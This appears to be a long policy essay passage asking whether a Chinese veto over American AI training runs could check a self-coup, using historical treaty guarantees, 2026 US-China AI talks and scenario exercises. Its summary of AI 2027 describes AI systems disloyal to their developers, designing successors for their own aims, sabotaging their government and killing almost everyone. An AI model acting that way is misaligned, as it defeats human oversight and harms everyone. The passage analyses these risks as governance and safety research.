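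The same treaty obliged Russia to protect Poland's territory. Polish nobles rose against the settlement, the Ottomans declared war on Russia, and in 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria divided among themselves about 211,000 square kilometres of Polish territory, where some 4.5 million people lived. Russia and Prussia cited the anarchy in Poland as justification in their agreement. Kordel remarks that much of the anarchy came from rules Russia had refused to let the Poles reform.

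During the 1780s many Polish nobles came to resent the Russian protectorate, and when Russia went to war with the Ottomans in 1787 they saw a chance to challenge it. A new sejm voted to raise an army of 100,000 and allied Poland with Prussia. On 3 May 1791 it adopted a constitution that abolished the liberum veto and made the throne hereditary.

Catherine waited until she had made peace with the Ottomans, in January 1792, and sent about 100,000 soldiers into Poland that May. A group of Polish magnates, the Confederation of Targowica, had invited her, saying that they were defending the nation's old liberties. Prussia refused to honour its alliance with Poland, arguing that the new constitution had changed the country it had allied with. The Polish king gave in that July. In January 1793 Russia and Prussia agreed on a second partition, in which Russia took about 250,000 square kilometres and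 Prussia about 58,000. The magnates had wanted their old constitution back, and most had not expected Poland to lose half its territory. A third partition in 1795 abolished what remained of the Polish state.

Catherine had a case under the wording of the treaty, because the reformers had changed the constitution without her approval. They had also rushed the vote through while many deputies were still away for Easter, so their opponents could call it a coup. But the reform would have given Poland a working government, so Catherine harmed the country by enforcing the old constitution as written. The Poles who had asked her to enforce it could not limit what she did next.

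A rule requiring a congressional committee to co-sign licences for AI chips could cause the same trouble. If every major state had to approve any change to the rule, a president could not abolish it, but Congress could not fix it without Beijing's consent either. If the committee turned out to be corrupt or too slow in an emergency, a lawful majority that wanted to replace it would be in the same position as the sejm after 1768. An expiry date for the rule would limit the damage, but anyone planning to seize power would then know how long to wait.

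### Cyprus: three guarantors and one coup

When Cyprus became independent from Britain in 1960, about four in five of its people were Greek Cypriots, many of whom wanted union with Greece. Most of the rest were Turkish Cypriots, many of whom preferred partition. The constitution divided power between the two communities. In the *Treaty of Guarantee* (Greek Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 1960), Cyprus promised to respect that constitution and not to enter any union with another state. Greece, Turkey and Britain guaranteed the island's independence and the "state of affairs" that the basic articles of the constitution had created. They also promised to prohibit, as far as it concerned them, any activity aimed at union or partition.

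Each guarantor had its own interest in the treaty. Turkey, whose coast is about 70 kilometres from Cyprus, wanted to keep the island from becoming part of Greece, and the treaty did that. Greece got a promise against partition, and Britain got a guarantee of its military bases on the island.

Under Article IV, the three guarantors must consult one another after a breach. If they cannot act together, each may act alone, but only "with the sole aim" of restoring the arrangements the treaty set up. The article doesn't specify whether "action" includes force. *International Law and Diplomacy on the Cyprus Question* lists arguments for a right of invasion, including the maxim that nobody is wronged by what he has consented to. Critics reply that the United Nations Charter forbids such force regardless of any treaty, and that Cyprus had little choice but to consent.

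The constitution broke down within four years. Fighting between the communities began in December 1963, and Turkish Cypriots left the government. Turkey prepared to invade in June 1964 but called off the invasion after President Lyndon Johnson warned that NATO might not defend Turkey if the Soviet Union responded.

On 15 July 1974 the Cypriot National Guard, under Greek officers, overthrew President Makarios and installed Nikos Sampson, a supporter of union with Greece. The military junta in Athens had organised the coup, so Greece, one of the three guarantors, was responsible for the breach. Turkey's prime minister flew to London to propose joint action, but Britain declined, although it had troops at its bases on the island. On 20 July Turkish forces landed in the north. Three days later the Greek junta collapsed, Sampson resigned, and the speaker of the Cypriot parliament became acting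 president, as the constitution provided.

Turkey's intervention had brought down the illegal government eight days after the coup, together with the dictatorship that had sponsored it. But Turkey kept its army on the island. In mid-August, after talks in Geneva failed, it attacked again and took more than a third of Cyprus. Well over 100,000 Greek Cypriots fled south, and most Turkish Cypriots in the south later moved north. In 1983 the north declared itself a state, which only Turkey recognises. The operation ended in partition, even though the treaty that had served as its legal ground prohibited partition.

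Turkey's defenders argue that there was no state of affairs left to re-establish, because the 1960 constitution had not worked since 1963. Many Turkish Cypriots had lived in besieged enclaves in the meantime, and the fall of Sampson, who had a reputation for violence against them, did not make them safe. On this view, only a separate territory could protect the people whom the treaty was meant to protect. That argument may justify protecting them, but it is harder to see how it justifies holding so much of the island for half a century under a clause that allowed only one aim.

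### What moved the guarantors

| Challenge | Guarantor | Was it free to act? | What it did | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish royalists, 1723 | Russia | Yes | Bribed deputies and sent its fleet | An alliance in 1724 |
| Gustav III's self-coup, 1772 | Russia | No, it was at war | Protested and threatened | Nothing |
| Gustav III's rule, 1774–87 | Russia | Mostly | Left him in power | A quieter Baltic until 1788 |
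| Polish constitution, 1791 | Russia | From January 1792 | Invaded in May 1792 | About 250,000 square kilometres |
| Breakdown in Cyprus, 1963–64 | Turkey | No, Washington objected | Threatened to invade | Nothing lasting |
| Coup in Cyprus, 1974 | Turkey | Yes | Invaded within a week | Control of the north |
| Coup in Cyprus, 1974 | Britain | Yes | Declined joint action | It kept its bases |

The guarantors defended arrangements that served them, and none did much to protect a constitution merely because it was lawful. Greece attacked the constitution it had guaranteed, and Russia stopped defending Polish liberty when it was offered Polish land.

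The cases fit less well with the idea that guarantors act whenever they are free to. Russia left Gustav alone for 13 years of relative peace, and Britain did not intervene in Cyprus in 1974, though it already had soldiers on the island. Freedom to act seems to have been necessary for the use of force, but the guarantor also needed a large enough stake. Britain's main interest in Cyprus was its bases, which it kept after both the coup and the invasion.

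Every guarantor that intervened with an army demanded concessions in return. Sweden conceded the least in 1723, when Russia used money and ships and the Riksdag did most to defend the constitution.

Seven decisions in three countries are a small and biased sample. A guarantee that deterred every plotter would leave no crisis to study, so the successes may be missing. Still, the guarantees did not deter well in these cases. Gustav went ahead despite his uncle's warning, and the Polish reformers did so knowing about the treaty of 1768. The junta in Athens had reason to hope that Washington would restrain Turkey, as it had ten years earlier. All of them acted when the guarantor seemed busy or likely to be held back by someone else.

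### How a computing veto differs from a guarantee

A guarantor that must send an army to enforce its right will do so only when stopping the change is worth more to it than avoiding the war. Suppose, using invented figures, that Russia gains 30 by keeping the Swedish crown weak, and that it loses 20 by invading in peacetime but 60 by invading while it is fighting the Ottomans. Russia would then invade in peacetime but stay out in 1772, during the Ottoman war. If it could have stopped Gustav by refusing a signature, and lost only 5 by doing so, it would have refused even during that war. Gustav and the Polish reformers waited until Russia's army was busy elsewhere, but someone trying to seize power against a computing veto could not succeed simply by waiting for such a moment.

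A veto that is easy to use also works against citizens, because the holder can use it over small grievances. Russia would not accept a loss of 20 from fighting to prevent a Swedish reform that harmed it by only 10, but it would accept a loss of 5 from refusing to sign. Most of what a lawful government wants to do with AI will annoy a rival at least a little.

A licence system would also reverse the effect of delay. Russia's foreign minister was slow, which gave Gustav three months to settle in, and by 1774 Russia's inaction had become acceptance. With licensing, the run would not have started until the minister had reviewed the file.

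Refusing to sign takes no territory and leaves no garrison, so a veto avoids the worst feature of the Polish and Cypriot cases. The holder of a veto can still ask for concessions, but can get only what the other side will give up for a signature, whereas Catherine could take what her army had occupied. A mistaken refusal is also easier to reverse than the division of Cyprus has been, because Beijing can sign the next day.

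A refusal cannot reverse a coup, so Beijing would have to decide before one happened. Turkey was able to wait. It acted five days after Makarios fell, when everyone could see who had broken the constitution, and Sampson still lost power. If Beijing signed and the president then seized power, its later refusals could deny him new models, but they would not put Congress back in session.

Refusing support also works only against someone who needs that support. Gustav needed loyal troops and money, and Russia supplied neither. France was best placed to stop him by refusing, because he was counting on its subsidies, but it wanted him to succeed.

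The treaty guarantees at least had a stated purpose. Article IV gave Turkey's critics a standard to hold it to, and even Nystad contained a promise that the Swedes could cite against Russia. None of the proposed vetoes over training runs would oblige China to defend the American constitution or forbid it to help someone overthrow it, so China could approve a usurper's training run without breaking its word. The two governments could write such a duty into an agreement, but a clause that let China judge whether an American president was legitimate would be very hard to get through the Senate, and the Communist Party would be no more willing to let the United States judge its general secretary.

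The old guarantees were also one-sided. Russia guaranteed the constitutions of Sweden and Poland, and neither country had any say in how Russians were ruled. Under a mutual veto, two nuclear powers could each answer a refusal with one of their own, which should make either side slower to exploit the other than Catherine was to exploit Poland. It also gives each a reason to approve the other's requests during a domestic crisis, because it may be the next to need approval.

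## What American and Chinese conduct and scenario exercises suggest

China was not the outside power in any of the historical cases, so any guess about how it would use a veto has to rest on its conduct elsewhere. Since a 1954 agreement with India, Chinese governments have professed five principles of peaceful coexistence, including non-interference in other states' internal affairs. A Chinese official who took non-interference literally would not want to help decide who governs the United States.

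### How China treats seizures of power elsewhere

Chinese governments have not always kept to the principle. Under Mao they supported communist rebels in Burma, Thailand and Malaya. More recently they have mostly accepted whoever holds power in a neighbouring country and looked after Chinese interests there. Beijing had been on good terms with Aung San Suu Kyi, Myanmar's civilian leader, before the army overthrew her elected government in February 2021. The state news agency Xinhua nevertheless called the removal of her ministers a "major cabinet reshuffle". China held up a UN Security Council statement condemning the coup, but within days accepted a milder one that called for the release of detainees.

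China interfered on both sides of Myanmar's civil war for the sake of order on its border. In late 2023 several rebel armies near the Chinese border attacked the junta's forces, and many analysts believe that China tolerated the offensive because the junta had failed to shut down scam centres that preyed on Chinese citizens. After the rebels took the city of Lashio in 2024, China pressed them to give it back, and they did in 2025.

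President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea is a closer parallel to the president in the opening case. On the night of 3 December 2024 he declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly, but its members got in and voted to end martial law. China's foreign ministry called this South Korea's internal affair and declined to comment. It complained only when Yoon, defending himself on television nine days later, accused Chinese nationals of spying. Kurt Campbell, the American deputy secretary of state, said Yoon had "badly misjudged", but the attempt had already failed, so Campbell risked little by saying this.

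If Beijing behaved towards Washington as it did towards Seoul, it would stay silent unless the American president threatened China. A run cannot go ahead without a signed licence, so that silence would protect Americans. It would protect them less if Chinese officials approved routine-looking applications without asking about American politics, and a habit of non-interference would encourage them to do so.

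### The Capitol riot and the two generals

On 6 January 2021 supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol to stop Congress from certifying Joe Biden's election. The next day the Chinese foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Hua Chunying, compared the scene with the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, which some American politicians had praised. She also wished Americans a quick return to peace and stability. *Global Times*, a Party newspaper, put photographs of the two crowds side by side and recalled that Nancy Pelosi had once called the Hong Kong demonstrations "a beautiful sight".

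The mockery was directed at audiences in China and Hong Kong, and it is no evidence of whether Beijing wanted Trump to stay in office. China had already congratulated Biden in November, later than most governments.

Private contacts between the two armed forces show more concern. On 30 October 2020, four days before the election, General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, telephoned General Li Zuocheng, who headed the Chinese military's joint staff. Milley told the Senate in September 2021 that intelligence reports had convinced him the Chinese feared an American attack. He said that the defence secretary had directed him to reassure them, and that he was certain Trump had no plan to attack.

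The generals spoke again on 8 January, two days after the riot. According to Milley, the Chinese had asked for the call on 31 December, before the riot. Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, who revealed the calls in their book *Peril* (2021), report that the riot had alarmed Li and that he was hard to calm. Milley told him that the American government was steady, even if democracy sometimes looked untidy.

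These calls are the best evidence that Chinese leaders see a constitutional crisis in Washington as a danger to themselves. They support the view that Beijing would consider American turmoil one of the worse possible outcomes, but they do not suggest that it wants to defend the American constitution. According to Milley, Woodward and Costa, Li wanted to know whether the United States would attack. All three accounts come from the American side.

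An aspirant can also try to calm the rival power's fear of attack. In the earlier example, Beijing refused a licence whenever it put the chance of hostile use above 5%, so a telephone call that lowered its estimate from 10% to 4% would persuade it to sign one. The president could make the call himself, or order a general who does not know about the coup to make it in good faith.

Military contacts might also help the president's opponents, since a general who refused to join a self-coup could tell his Chinese counterpart what the new model was for. Doing so would put him at great personal risk. Although other officials had listened in on both of Milley's calls, Trump accused him of treason over them and wrote in 2023 that in earlier times the punishment would have been death. If AI systems had replaced most senior officers, fewer people could warn Beijing.

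### What Beijing may have wanted in private

In August 2020 William Evanina, the head of American counterintelligence, said that Beijing wanted Trump to lose the presidential election because it found him unpredictable. In a declassified assessment of March 2021, American intelligence agencies concluded with high confidence that China had considered trying to influence the result and decided against it. They judged that China wanted stable relations with the United States and thought neither outcome valuable enough to risk getting caught. One senior analyst, responsible for cyber threats, thought instead that China had taken at least some steps against Trump.

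A lawful right to refuse would change that calculation, because Beijing could act on a mild preference without running a covert operation. But the 2020 election also differed from a power grab, because voters could replace either candidate's government after four years. A Chinese leadership that was indifferent between the candidates might care much more about a ruler who could not be removed.

Chinese politicians and scholars have written about American disorder as both an opportunity and a threat. Five days after the riot, Xi Jinping told senior officials that the world was in turmoil but that time and momentum were on China's side. Readers rushed to buy *America Against America*, a 1991 book about the internal conflicts of the United States by Wang Huning, who had since joined the Party's top leadership. Sellers offered secondhand copies for thousands of dollars. Chinese internet users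 had already given Trump a nickname that credits him with building up China, on the theory that his mistakes made it stronger.

The more anxious writing concerns what an American leader in trouble might do abroad. In September 2020 Hu Xijin, then editor of *Global Times*, warned on Twitter that Trump might attack Chinese-held islands with drones to help his re-election. Hu's warning came a month before Milley's first call and matches the fear Milley described. Wang Jisi, a scholar of the United States at Peking University, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* in 2021 that Chinese leaders have long seen American attempts to change China's political system as the greatest threat to their security. Leaders who hold that view might feel less threatened by an American president who had stopped believing in elections than by one who wanted to spread them abroad.

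These writers also doubt that a change of American leader makes much difference to China. Before the 2024 election, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University called the two candidates "two bowls of poison". Scholars and editors do not decide Chinese policy, and censors limit what they can publish about their leaders' fears. But if officials share Zhao's opinion, they have little reason to give up anything valuable to stop a particular person from ruling the United States.

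### Washington and Xi's concentration of power

Xinhua announced on 25 February 2018 that the Party wanted to remove the two-term limit on China's presidency. The White House press secretary, Sarah Sanders, said the next day that this was a decision for China. Trump privately told donors in Florida on 3 March, according to a recording obtained by CNN, that Xi was now "president for life", that this was great, and that Americans might have to try it some day. The audience laughed, and he may have been joking. Eight days later the National People's Congress approved the change by 2,958 votes to two.

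This was a mild test of American principle, because the amendment followed China's legal procedure and the presidency matters less than Xi's posts as head of the Party and of the armed forces, which had no formal term limits. Still, neither the public statement nor the private remark shows any American interest in defending a limit on Xi.

John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time, describes a more revealing exchange in his memoir *The Room Where It Happened* (2020). Over dinner in Buenos Aires in December 2018, Xi said he wanted to work with Trump for six more years. Trump replied that people were saying he should be exempt from the two-term limit, and Xi remarked that the United States held too many elections. Trump called the book lies, and Bolton had left the administration on bad terms, so the story deserves some caution. Six more years would also have taken Trump only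 to about the end of a lawful second term. If Bolton is right, an American president raised the idea of staying past the constitutional limit with China's leader and got a friendly answer, but Xi may just have been polite because the dinner was about tariffs.

American officials later spoke much more harshly about Xi, but Washington did very little to stop him from gathering more power. In July 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called him a believer in a bankrupt totalitarian ideology and urged free countries to induce China to change. Biden called him a dictator in 2023. The sanctions of those years punished Chinese officials for repression in Xinjiang and Hong Kong, and none were for ending term limits. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in 2021 that the United States was not trying to transform China's political system.

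By late 2026 American officials were describing relations with China in terms of the personal ties between Trump and Xi. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech that these ties now defined relations between the two countries (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026), and he portrayed them as a genuine friendship (Associated Press, *Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calls for more balanced US-China trade ties*, 2026). Nine days later the presidents met in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes Trump assuring Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

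Leaders flatter each other at summits, and the American government had tightened restrictions on AI chips that same week. Yet a leader who really believed that peace depended on him and his counterpart would have a reason to want the other to stay in office. He would be unlikely to protect the Central Committee or Congress if either tried to remove his friend. Their closeness would also make it easier for one to privately ask the other for a signature.

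### What the two governments have agreed on AI

The talks on AI grew out of trade negotiations. After the trade talks of 20–23 September 2026, China's commerce ministry said that Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng would lead a dialogue on AI and had already held its first session (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

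After Xi's state visit to Washington that week, both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares their statements, which use almost the same words. Both governments promise to exchange views on "risks and benefits" and to meet again in or by November, but the White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

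In September, Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that by 17 November officials still had not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert.

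Bessent has been clearer about the subjects he wants to discuss, which could include AI agents that nobody can control and non-state actors gaining cyber or biological weapons capabilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, but warned that their interests would not always coincide.

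At the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent went further the next day, describing an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

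Trump also announced on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", a change from his earlier opposition, but he did not say what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). It is unclear whether the Shenzhen meeting counted as the second session of the dialogue or whether Bessent and He still had to hold that session before the end of the month.

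The announced terms do not cover a leader or company that turns AI against its own country's constitution, and they give neither government a say in the other's training runs. The officials may have discussed such things in private, though a treasury secretary would be very unlikely to ask Beijing for protection against his own president. Trump also seems unlikely to accept a Chinese veto over American training runs. VOA quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation", and such a veto would be a strong example of that.

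### What the channel and the human-control rule could do

The incident channel would give Beijing a direct way to warn Washington about a corporate seizure. A company chief might fit Bessent's category of non-state actors with dangerous cyber capabilities. But the two governments may know too little about their own companies to use the channel well. In their article on what the channel needs, *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, Lee and Hedlin point out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal body for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year. China's government has broad authority over its companies but divides oversight among several agencies.

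In a self-coup, Beijing's warning would go to the people it was about. The president appoints the officials who answer the channel, and he could describe the warning as a Chinese provocation. Crisis lines between the two countries have also failed because one side did not want to talk. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

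A promise of human control is less relevant to a coup than it sounds, because it is meant to stop machines from starting wars by themselves. A president who personally commands robot soldiers would be keeping that promise. The danger in a self-coup is that the robots replace all the other people whose cooperation he would otherwise need.

Requiring a commander to confirm each strike would preserve some of the human reluctance that has stopped past rulers. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, asks whether this would be required or whether a single approval for a whole operation would be enough. If one approval is enough, the president can give it. Suppose instead that an operation involves 200 strikes and 20 officers each have to confirm ten of them. If each officer independently has a 10% chance of refusing an illegal order, the chance that all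 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. These figures are invented, and in practice one refusal might stop only ten strikes, or might encourage other officers to refuse.

The rule as announced does not go that far. According to Centrum.cz, neither government has published any rules or ways to check compliance, and the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting does not mention limits on military systems. The two presidents also seem to have had foreign operations in mind, and using robots to arrest members of Congress might not count as a "major military operation".

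A mutual veto is becoming less technically feasible. Bessent told CNBC that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it could still buy under licence because it was building its own. Trump said he would accept selling China no chips, although he thought this would push it to make more of its own. If each country trains its models on chips that it designed alone, neither will have a way to veto the other's use of its models unless they deliberately build one.

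### Deals and coups in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, is the best-known attempt to imagine how governments would behave once AI becomes far more capable. It is a detailed story that draws partly on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis in assigned roles. In the story, a leading American company finds that its most advanced AI may be working against the company. A small oversight committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the AI, and the story then splits into two endings.

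In the "race" ending, the committee carries on because it fears China will catch up. The AI designs a successor to serve its own aims, and governments come to depend on that successor. China's AI is also disloyal. The two systems negotiate a peace treaty between their countries, which a jointly designed AI is supposed to enforce for both sides. That AI instead serves the two systems, which later kill almost everyone. The mutual control arrangement protects neither government because both rely on disloyal AIs to design and check it.

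In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts down the suspect model and builds safer ones. The United States then has an AI that obeys the committee, which raises the possibility of a power grab. Some people close to the committee suggest that the company's chief executive and head of security secretly make the AI loyal to themselves. Both men refuse but tell nobody. Later, committee members who distrust one another push for formal rules on who may instruct the AI, and Congress and the courts demand a share of control.

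Kokotajlo and his co-authors thus treat a seizure of power by a few insiders as a serious danger. The restraints they imagine are domestic, and China does nothing to prevent the seizure. One reason may be that China has no means to do so in the story, since no American training run depends on its consent. Beijing would also have known little about a conversation among three or four people.

This ending includes a deal with China too. Both countries begin to make tamper-evident chips that run only treaty-compliant AI, and inspectors from both sides check the chips in neutral countries. But China's AI is still disloyal to the Party and betrays it in dealings with the American AI. Around 2030, protests spread across China, the Party's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them, and a bloodless, drone-assisted coup leads to elections. The United States comes to dominate a new world government.

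So the American system helps to carry out an AI-enabled coup against the Chinese regime instead of preventing one. By the tests used for one-party states this is a seizure of power, because AI makes the cooperation of the Party and the army unnecessary, even though many readers would welcome the elections that follow. A Chinese official who found the story plausible would be reluctant to let Washington hold any key to Chinese computing, and might also conclude that the United States would use a veto to choose China's rulers rather than to preserve the existing rules for choosing them.

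AI 2027 presents its slowdown ending as one that could conceivably go fairly well, and does not recommend it as a plan. The ending also depends on the Chinese AI being disloyal to the Party and the American AI being loyal to its committee. If the loyalties were reversed, the same chips and treaty could lead to regime change in Washington.

### Exercises with live players

Players in a tabletop exercise can surprise its designers, which can't happen in a written story. In *Intelligence Rising*, developed by researchers including Shahar Avin and Ross Gruetzemacher, teams play governments and leading AI companies in the United States and China. Over several rounds, each spanning years, they invest in research, choose policies and negotiate, sometimes in secret. Facilitators decide the outcomes of their moves.

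In 2024 Gruetzemacher, Avin and two colleagues described what facilitators had seen in 43 games over four years. Teams often reached international agreements, which then came under strain. Companies and their governments wanted different things, and theft of AI systems could change the course of a game. These results mildly support the idea that rivals would agree to shared controls, but they also give reason to doubt that the controls would hold. However, the games usually set teams against each other, and the members of each team share the same aims, so a game in which one team represents the United States cannot easily include a president who secretly works against the rest of his own government.

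RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises on crises caused by advanced AI. In its "robot insurgency" scenario, which it described in 2025, players acted as senior American officials after a deadly attack by AI systems. Much of their difficulty came from having to respond before they knew whether a foreign state, a terrorist group or the AI itself was responsible. Chinese officials reviewing a suspicious licence application would similarly have to judge who was really behind a run and for what purpose, but they would have only the application to investigate rather than an attack.

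An exercise without any advanced AI comes closer to a self-coup. In June 2020 the Transition Integrity Project, founded by the law professor Rosa Brooks and the historian Nils Gilman, had more than 100 former officials, campaign staff and other experts play out four possible results of that year's presidential election. Teams represented the two campaigns, elected politicians from both parties, government officials and the media, and dice helped decide whether risky moves succeeded. Brooks reported that every game except the one with a decisive Biden victory ended close to catastrophe, with violence in the streets and a constitutional deadlock.

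The project anticipated much of what happened the following January, including pressure on officials to overturn results. But its teams represented American groups, and none could stop the president by withholding something he needed from abroad.

None of these exercises tested whether a rival with a veto over computing would use it to block a power grab. A game that tested this would give the American president a private goal, such as staying in office, and require a Chinese team to approve his training run. The Chinese players would see only his application, some public news and perhaps one unreliable intelligence report, and he could offer them concessions. Organisers would then repeat the game with a lawful president who submitted the same application for an ordinary military purpose.

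The comparison matters because a high refusal rate alone would prove little. Suppose the Chinese team refused the usurper in 14 of 20 games and the lawful president in 13 of 20. The veto would have stopped most coups, but only by stopping most runs. If it refused 14 usurpers and four lawful presidents, the players would at least have been able to tell the two apart and have wanted to. (These results are hypothetical.)

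Even a well-designed game would show what its players find plausible, not what the Politburo or the White House would do. American and British researchers who play Chinese leaders bring their own ideas of what such leaders want. They do not fear arrest if they choose badly, and they lose nothing real when they turn down a concession. Players may also block a coup because they know the exercise is about coups. Former Chinese officials would make better players, though they might hesitate to show American organisers how Beijing would respond to a power struggle in Washington.
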